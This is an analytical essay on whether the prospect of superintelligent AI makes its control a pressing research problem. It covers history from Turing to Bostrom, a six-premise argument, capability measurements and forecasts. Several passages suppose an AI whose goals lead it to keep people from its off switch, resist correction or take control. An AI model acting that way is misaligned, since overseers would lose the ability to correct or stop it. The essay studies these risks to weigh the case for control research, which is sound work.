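# Does the prospect of AI smarter than humans make its control a pressing research problem?

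## The claim, its terms and its premises

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do tasks that require thought when people do them. Since soon after the first electronic computers were built, some AI researchers have expected machines to surpass human intelligence one day. Such machines could help with problems like cancer and climate change, but many of these researchers now warn that they could also do great harm if their goals differ from human ones. On this view, learning to control them is a pressing research problem that today's researchers should work on before anyone builds such a machine.

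The claim was discussed publicly in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, who researches AI at MIT, put the chance of losing control within a few decades "way above 50%" if companies race on unchecked. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thought today's systems were nowhere near humans' general capabilities. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected AI to take years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills. Much of this disagreement is about timing, but a date alone does not settle whether to begin the research now, which is the part of the claim that needs the most care.

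### What the words mean

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Intelligence here means only competence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) adopts a definition that measures it by how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments, which does not require consciousness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the paper's term for a system that at least equals humans over a wide variety of cognitive tasks. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in the sense that its moves tend towards checkmate from most positions, whether or not it wishes for anything.

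Surveys of AI researchers often use a different threshold, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A forecast of HLMI is not a forecast of superintelligence, because either could exist without the other. A set of machines that only slightly outperformed human workers at every job, including plumbing, would count as HLMI without being superintelligent. A system that far surpassed every living mathematician and strategist but cost more to run than the staff it replaced would be a superintelligence, but too expensive to count as HLMI.

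Control means keeping an AI system's behaviour within what people want, though some researchers use the word more narrowly. The two broad approaches are alignment, in which designers try to make the system aim at what people intend, and restriction, which limits what the system can do without changing its goals. Examples of restriction include cutting the system off from networks, confining it to narrow tasks and keeping the ability to switch it off.

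In practice the two depend on each other. One open problem that Everitt and colleagues list is corrigibility, which means that a system cooperates when people try to correct a mistake in its design. An off switch is a restriction, but a weak one if the system's goals give it reason to keep people away from the switch. Restriction can also make AI less useful. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested to Everitt and colleagues that AI could become superhumanly capable as a collection of specialised tools, with no single system that plans towards its own goals. But they worry that a more general system is more useful, so competing organisations may build one anyway.

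The phrase "what people want" does not specify which people. Daniel Dewey, excerpted in Conn's *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (2015) for the Future of Life Institute, limits the control problem to systems that take resources people need or neglect their interests while pursuing a task. A government that uses an obedient superintelligence to oppress its citizens is a separate danger. Solving the control problem would not remove that danger and might make it worse, because a tyrant would want an obedient machine.

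A problem is "pressing" when postponing work on it is expected to do more harm than good. The word is stronger than "important" or "worthwhile". Dewey thought superintelligence quite unlikely within the next few decades and called further study of its control "worthwhile". Someone could agree that the study is worthwhile and still think it can wait. Whether it can wait depends heavily on the lead time, the years of research needed before a method of control is ready to use.

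### From Turing's broadcast to Bostrom's book

The British mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer before the war, made the first part of the argument in a radio talk. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), given on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, he said that machine thinking, once begun, would probably soon outstrip human powers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of such warnings, quotes his conclusion: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." In another talk that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a countermeasure, but only to add that people would feel humbled as a species even if it worked.

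Nine years later Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), questioned the switch, because a person can use it only after learning that it is needed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped the line six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once the machine is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", a problem that decades later became known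 as the alignment problem.

Wiener made an early form of the argument that control has to be ready in advance, and he did so without assuming superintelligence. His evidence was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, and he expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time. He worried about machines' speed and about learning machines reaching conclusions by steps their designers no longer follow. Human understanding of such machines should therefore grow in step with their performance, since criticism that arrives after the machine has finished its task is useless. He also doubted that full control was possible, writing that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

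I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German ciphers alongside Turing, added an argument that later writers took up. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at all such work could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) allowed that this might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

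Good's better-known statement came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But a machine that gives honest and usable advice on its own control is already under control to a fair degree, and Good did not explain where that first docility would come from. If it could be taken for granted, the machine would supply the method of controlling it, nobody would have to do the research beforehand, and control would not be a pressing problem.

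Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He had the Cold War in mind and thought better minds were the way out of it. He recommended haste even though he accepted that machines would surpass people, that the stakes were enormous and that control was not guaranteed. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, found that Good later changed his view. In a biographical note of 1998, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

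In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) developed these scattered remarks into a sustained case. He quoted Good's passage, including its condition that the machine be docile, and complained that the founders of AI had mostly not considered machines cleverer than people or the risk in building them. He acknowledged that forecasters since the 1940s had tended to place human-level AI about twenty years ahead, and that the date had receded by about a year every year. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes Good, for example, as thinking an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. Bostrom took these failed forecasts to show that the pioneers had underestimated the difficulty, but not by how much. He also thought the prospect deserved the utmost seriousness even if its probability was moderately small.

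Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* to "The control problem". He made the case for working on it soon in the last chapter, which Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 29*. On Bostrom's account, a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. This hardly matters for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which better-equipped people or machines can answer later, but it matters a great deal for questions about AI safety. He added that people should prefer problems that are "elastic" to effort, meaning that a given amount of work yields a lot.

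### The six premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI will one day outmatch humans intellectually.
2. Capability on that scale could do great good or great harm.
3. The goals of such a system may diverge from human interests.
4. Control must be ready before such a system exists, and it takes years to develop.
5. Researchers can do useful work on control now.
6. This work is worth more than its rivals for the same people and money.

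Conclusion: control is a pressing research problem.

The first premise is deliberately undated. Someone who expects superintelligence in a century accepts it as fully as someone who expects it next year, so neither Mitchell's remark about today's systems nor West's guess of years or decades contradicts it. Dates matter in premise 4, which compares them with the lead time.

The argument needs both premise 2 and premise 3. A highly capable system that served human interests would be welcome, and a weak system with the wrong goals would be a nuisance that someone could switch off. The combination is a problem because, as Everitt and colleagues argue, when two agents of very different intelligence pursue conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. Premise 3 is only that the goals may diverge, not that they will.

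Some opponents of premise 4 accept all the premises before it. In a scenario from *Superintelligence FAQ*, machines reach average human intelligence around 2070 and take another fifty years to surpass the smartest people. On that schedule, there is little point in planning now, because people in 2070 will be far better equipped to do it. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accepts that AI poses problems nobody can currently solve, but he distinguishes unsolved problems that we can rationally expect to solve from those that we can't. Pointing out that control is unsolved does not show which kind of problem it is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario CBS News cites, sees the same optimism in AI companies and considers it reckless. It complains that the industry has persuaded itself that control "can be figured out on the fly".

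Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known denial of premise 5 in an interview that Grace reproduces. He compared work on the danger to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said there might be a problem one day, perhaps in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively. Good's paper gives this objection some support. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. This guess was close, since today's leading systems are neural networks, but it is still hard to name a useful experiment on control that he could have run in 1965.

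Ng worried more about AI's effect on jobs, which leads to premise 6. People who could study control could also study vaccines, or the harms that present AI systems do. This premise is the easiest of the six to leave out, because the others make control seem so important.

### Why a great danger is not yet a pressing problem

Many statements of the case stop after the third premise. For example, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, ends with the thesis that human extinction is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. Even if that thesis is true, it does not establish when anyone should start work on control.

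Premises 1 to 3 don't by themselves make a problem pressing, because a danger can have the same features without being urgent. For example, the Sun will expand billions of years from now and make the Earth uninhabitable. This is certain, catastrophic and against every human interest, so it meets the counterparts of premises 1 to 3 better than superintelligence does. Still, research on it doesn't need to start now, because people a million years from now can take up the problem with better tools and will have lost nothing by waiting.

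An asteroid due to strike in fifty years would be a pressing problem if deflecting it were expected to take forty. That is true even though fifty years is further off than many forecasts for superintelligence, and most of today's engineers will have retired by then. If the work took exactly forty years, it could safely start in nine, but estimates for large projects are seldom exact. If it is equally likely to take any time between thirty and fifty years, a start today finishes in time, while each year of delay adds five percentage points to the chance of finishing too late, which reaches one half after ten years.

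A little notation shows what separates the two cases. Let *q* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm if people meet it unprepared, *p* the amount by which a delay raises the chance of being unprepared, and *S* everything the delay saves, including what the same people would achieve elsewhere in the meantime. The problem is pressing when

*q* × *p* × *H* > *S*.

For the Sun, *q* is 1 and *H* is as large as possible, but *p* is practically zero, so the product is too. For the asteroid, *p* is 0.05 for each year of delay. Premises 1 to 3 concern only *q* and *H*, so they could all be certainly true even if *p* were zero.

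Bostrom's remark about small probabilities applies to *q* in the formula, but it doesn't help with *p*. Everitt and colleagues defend the same thought with the example of a city that puts up earthquake-safe buildings although an earthquake is unlikely. Similarly, if the asteroid had only a one in twenty chance of hitting, a year's delay would still carry an expected loss of a quarter of one per cent of *H*, which is vast when *H* is a civilisation. But the city also needs a reason to build now rather than later, which is that the earthquake might come next year and reinforcing a city takes a long time.

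Small changes to the asteroid story show why premises 5 and 6 are also needed. Suppose that designing the deflector requires knowing the asteroid's exact orbit, which no telescope can measure for another eight years. Design work this year would then not finish the deflector any sooner, so *p* for a year's delay falls to zero, and the engineers may as well do something else until the telescope is ready. Or suppose that a second asteroid of the same size will strike in forty-five years, and that only one team in the world can deflect either. The first asteroid is as dangerous as before, but the team now has a stronger reason to work on the second, so *S* is higher.

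The asteroid story supplies an arrival date and a lead time, but nobody knows either figure for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project thinks it could emerge in one to ten years, and others say decades. The early end of that range matters more than the middle. If control takes twenty years to develop and there is a one in ten chance that superintelligence comes within fifteen, then starting today has at least a one in ten chance of being too late, even if the median forecast is much later. The comparison also assumes that people can't affect the arrival date, but superintelligence arrives only if somebody builds it, so the time available is partly a matter of choice.

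## Whether AI will outmatch humans intellectually

Premise 1 gives no date, so defending it requires only reasons to think that machines can reach and surpass human-level intelligence, and that people will not stop developing them before then. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the most careful version of this defence in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that this will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will in turn lead to superintelligence, which he places as far above the cleverest human as the cleverest human is above a mouse. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

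### From brains to superintelligence

One of Chalmers' arguments for human-level AI is based on biology, which suggests that the brain is a machine, meaning a system whose parts interact according to laws. Technology should eventually be able to simulate such a machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation would be a human-level AI. Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain follows rules as a conventional program does, and the physicist Roger Penrose holds that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. But both allow that the brain may be some other kind of mechanism, which engineers could in principle use in artificial systems. John Searle argued that even a perfect simulation might have no mind, but this does not affect premise 1, which is only about competence.

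The argument would fail if a non-physical mind steered the brain in ways that no machine could copy. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this one. He doesn't think the matter is entirely settled.

His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. But evolution may have succeeded by luck. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about it would live on such a planet, so evolution's success here is poor evidence that the task is easy. Shulman and Bostrom examined this problem in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). The argument from the brain doesn't have this problem, since engineers can study a working brain however improbable its origin was.

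Whether AI can surpass human intelligence depends on the method that produces the first human-level AI. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar limitation, because once a simulation behaves like the original brain, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers therefore relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution would all qualify, and today's leading systems come from machine learning.

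If human-level AI is possible, smarter AI is impossible only if humans happen to be at a limit of intelligence, or at the limit of what they can build. Little supports either view. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists some of the brain's physical constraints. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, roughly ten million times slower than a computer chip's clock, and the brain has to fit inside a skull. These constraints are better evidence that AI could be faster and larger than that it could be cleverer, and Chalmers does not count speed as intelligence. Speed would still matter a great deal, because a machine that only equalled a good mathematician but thought a thousand times faster would do a year of her thinking in under nine hours.

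It is harder to say how far beyond the human level machines could go. Good argued that clever machines would design cleverer ones. Chalmers adopts this argument and points out that it assumes each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it started.

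Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a tension between how much AI can add to research and how much more effort each advance takes. Some programs can already propose and test changes to themselves, but Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that this does not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. If machine-led gains did level off, premise 1 would depend on human researchers continuing to improve the methods, and superintelligence might take much longer.

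People have strong incentives to keep developing more capable AI. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that leading companies expect AI to develop its own successors without humans in 2027 or 2028. These companies have products to sell, so their plans are better evidence of intent than of likely success. People could also deliberately prevent AI from outmatching humans, and some of the same companies have backed a voluntary slowdown, but a slowdown would only delay that outcome. To make premise 1 false, prevention would have to last indefinitely and cover every country able to build such a system.

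### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, disputes the assumption made so far that intelligence is something a machine can have more of. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that intelligence is many separate capacities, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. For example, a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no human could do, and a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

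François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always specialised for a body and an environment. He doubted that a human brain would do well in an octopus's body. He also thought that most human problem-solving ability lies outside individual brains, in the tools, books and institutions of a civilisation.

Chalmers had already shown how to make the argument without a single scale of intelligence, by using two specific capacities instead. The capacity *G* has to be self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with even more. Programming ability is one candidate. The capacity *H* is whatever people care about, such as scientific reasoning or the ability to make weapons, and it has to rise when *G* rises far enough. If people can build a system with more *G* than they have, both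 capacities should rise rapidly. The drawback is that one has to check the link between *G* and *H* separately for each *H*. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

Premise 1 requires even less than this, since a machine could beat the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, one task at a time, without any single quantity that explains its success. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) make a similar point in reply to people who regard intelligence as a messy collection of task-specific tricks. They argue that a machine that mastered the tricks humans use would still be dangerous.

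Chollet's point about environments is harder to dismiss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, answered in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that human brains evolved on the savannah but went on to build spacecraft, so a specialised intelligence can still be quite general. That is true, but the people who built spacecraft also needed factories and test sites. A brilliant machine that had to wait for laboratory results might pass humans in mathematics long before it passed them in biology. Kelly and Chollet give good reasons to expect machines to overtake people at very different times in different fields, and current measurements are similarly uneven.

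### What present systems can do

The best-known measure of AI progress is the "50 per cent time horizon" from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, however long the model itself spends on them.

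On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, and its doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

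A week's horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a week, because half the attempts fail and the original tasks come from software engineering, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. It works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but less well where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

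In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart of AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds far shorter horizons on actual research. At an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam makes little use of data from Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed figures, so his comparison may not hold for every leading company.

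The research institute Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), while GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a score of about 126. METR used Anthropic's version of the index during an eleven-week visit to the company and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

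That estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine much of the evidence.

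The phrase "twice as fast" also raises a measurement problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which each extra unit means the same improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Benchmarks can roughly rank models, but they can't show how much better one is than another. Chalmers noticed the same difficulty with intelligence, since an argument for an explosion that succeeds on one scale will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. This does little to weaken premise 1, which is mainly about whether AI or humans are more capable, but it matters more for forecasts that extrapolate a trend.

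### Whether learning from data can get there

Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim a proof that the present approach cannot reach human-like intelligence. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation and that a human-like program could exist. Their claim is about the cost of finding it. They imagine an engineer who can sample examples of situations together with behaviour that a human might show in them. The engineer's task is to find a program *A*, of limited size, that behaves like a human noticeably more often than random guessing would. For a situation *s* drawn from the relevant distribution, the condition is

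Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε,

where *B* is the set of possible behaviours, *B*ₛ contains those that a human might show in *s*, and ε is a small margin. The proof is meant to show that any learning method able to do this in a practical amount of time could also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. On that widely held belief, no such method exists.

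In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy points out that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are related. No learning method can learn every conceivable pattern, but human behaviour is one highly structured pattern, and the proof does not show that it is one of the hard ones. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that every learning system is better suited to some patterns than to others.

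Without that repair, the proof might also rule out tasks that computers already do well. Recognising faces, for example, would be intractable too if faces and names could follow any pattern whatever. Even if the proof were sound, premise 1 could still be true, because a machine can outmatch humans without resembling them, just as the best chess programs beat people without playing like them.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, does not expect language models, which learn chiefly by predicting the next piece of text, to reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that if each word has an independent chance *e* of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is one in a thousand, this probability is about 37 per cent for a thousand words and about one in 22,000 for ten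 thousand.

The argument is weak where it says that errors are irrecoverable, because a model can run its own code, see an error and try again. Models could hardly complete half of a set of week-long tasks if they could never recover from a mistake. LeCun's other argument is stronger. He thinks that text alone teaches a system too little about the physical world, and that a system needs an internal model of the world to plan and to predict the effects of its actions. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a design for such a system. If he is right, many forecasts give dates that are too early, but he is trying to reach human-level AI by a different route, so he supports premise 1.

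Others object more generally that there is no clear path from current systems to general intelligence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that researchers will need all the available time to develop safety mechanisms, which addresses the urgency of the work but not the objection about the path. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that the current approach may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Such a plateau would delay superintelligence, perhaps by a long time, but AI has been through several periods of disappointment, and researchers went on to find other methods.

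### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether intellectual superiority is the right thing to look at. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything, but over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised work around them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

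Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors, mostly because they have better technology, and people who use AI will become more powerful still. At some tasks, they think AI has little room to exceed human performance. For example, they doubt that AI will forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially those who work in teams and use simple software.

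Slow adoption is mainly an objection to premise 2. A system that diagnoses better than any doctor is no less capable if hospitals take thirty years to adopt it. Adoption may also be quick where it matters most, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside has seen it.

The claim about ceilings contradicts premise 1, at least for some tasks. It is plausible for elections, where chance limits what any forecaster can know, but much less so for mathematics or engineering, where a problem that no living human can solve can still have a solution. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America quotes him as welcoming the move towards such tests.

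One difficulty with comparing AI to tool-using humans is that the comparison assumes people can control their AI. People with powerful AI might well keep up with a powerful AI that acted alone, but only if they could rely on their own systems to do what they wanted.

### From "ever" to "when"

These objections are better reasons to expect AI to outmatch humans later than to rule it out, and forecasters disagree widely about how much later. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the answers collected in December 2024. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose superforecasters have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter predictions. The AI Futures Project's latest figures are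 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
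| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |

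Much of the spread in the forecasts comes from their definitions. Metaculus's "first general AI system" has to pass a long conversation test against human judges, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on exam questions and programming problems. A system could do all of that and still be a worse lawyer than most lawyers. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a machine that outperforms nine out of ten lawyers, and does the same in every other desk-based profession. The Institute's dates also assume that such a machine arrives before 2100, to which its experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent. Their median date of 2050 therefore implies only about a 40 per cent chance, half of 80, that it arrives by then.

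Lifland and colleagues ask about a narrower job. They define a superhuman AI researcher as existing roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system might be of no use to a surgeon. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* quotes Henry Papadatos of the French organisation SaferAI, who says that the term AGI made sense when AI systems were very narrow but means less now that they are fairly general.

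An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. Yet AI Impacts' respondents put the two milestones 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap. Neither date deserves much confidence when descriptions of nearly the same event produce such different dates. The date for the task milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), has also moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042, and the newest responses predate all the 2026 measurements.

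The AI Futures Project's dates have moved faster, and in both directions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI taking over coding and AI research in 2027. In December 2025 the group's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026 one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August the group reported little further change (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

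The biggest single reason for November's jump was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that using AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. To their credit, they report that three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. But the new date relies heavily on one uncertain estimate whose main evidence is not public. They also say that the modelling may contain errors, although they think it very unlikely that these would undermine the main conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

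Even the latest date in the table, 2098, falls within this century. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Most of these dates are for machines at or somewhat above the human level. Only Lifland and colleagues' forecast, for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, comes close to superintelligence. Superintelligence could come months after the other milestones if each generation of machines improves the next in proportion, or decades after them if the gains keep shrinking.

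## What superintelligence could do for cancer and climate change

Premise 2 is that capability far above the human level could do great good or great harm. People who hope for the good often mention cancer and climate change. How much a superintelligence would help with either depends on what is slowing progress. It could supply missing ideas, but growing cells and enrolling patients would still take time, and power lines would still take years to build.

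### Where more intelligence helps

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the most detailed optimistic forecasts. Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It roughly fits the definition of superintelligence, at least for work that people can do at a computer.

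Amodei then suggests looking at the marginal return to intelligence, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. In economics, a marginal return is the benefit of adding one more unit of something, such as one more pilot to an air force. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes.

Amodei names five things that limit how much greater intelligence can achieve. Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time however clever the experimenter is. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than accelerators can test. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today. Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming anyone also slow progress, and the laws of physics set a final limit. Most of these constraints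 loosen with time. For example, an AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. Amodei therefore expects the constraints to hold AI back badly at first, and AI to find ways around them later.

Amodei thinks more intelligence would speed up biology a great deal. He estimates that major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in the field. Examples include CRISPR, a method of editing genes, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

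His evidence is that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and that many of the discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. This is decent evidence that good ideas were scarce, but it comes only from successes. Many other clever ideas looked just as promising before they failed in animals or patients, because the researchers lacked facts about the body that only experiments could supply.

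Amodei accepts part of this point. He is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and not everything will go right the first time. He also says that he had no rigorous method for drawing up his list of likely achievements.

He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could each fall by 95 per cent or more. He points out that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades, and concludes that human scientists are on track to eliminate most cancer this century anyway. At that rate, deaths would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, but the 95 per cent fall he thinks possible would take almost 150 years. Part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which better laboratory work would not have speeded up.

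### From a molecule to a medicine

In *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), Paul and colleagues estimate that a new medicine typically takes 13.5 years to develop, with 5.5 before the first human trial and 8 in trials and regulatory review. An AI that made discovery instantaneous would still leave those 8 years, so development would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

This arithmetic gives the wait for a single drug, but AI could also increase the number of drugs. If it supplied fifty good candidates at once, and hospitals could run that many trials, patients would still wait eight years but would then get many new medicines. AI might also choose better candidates. Paul and colleagues estimate that only about 12 per cent of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. Doubling that share would double the supply of new medicines without shortening any trial.

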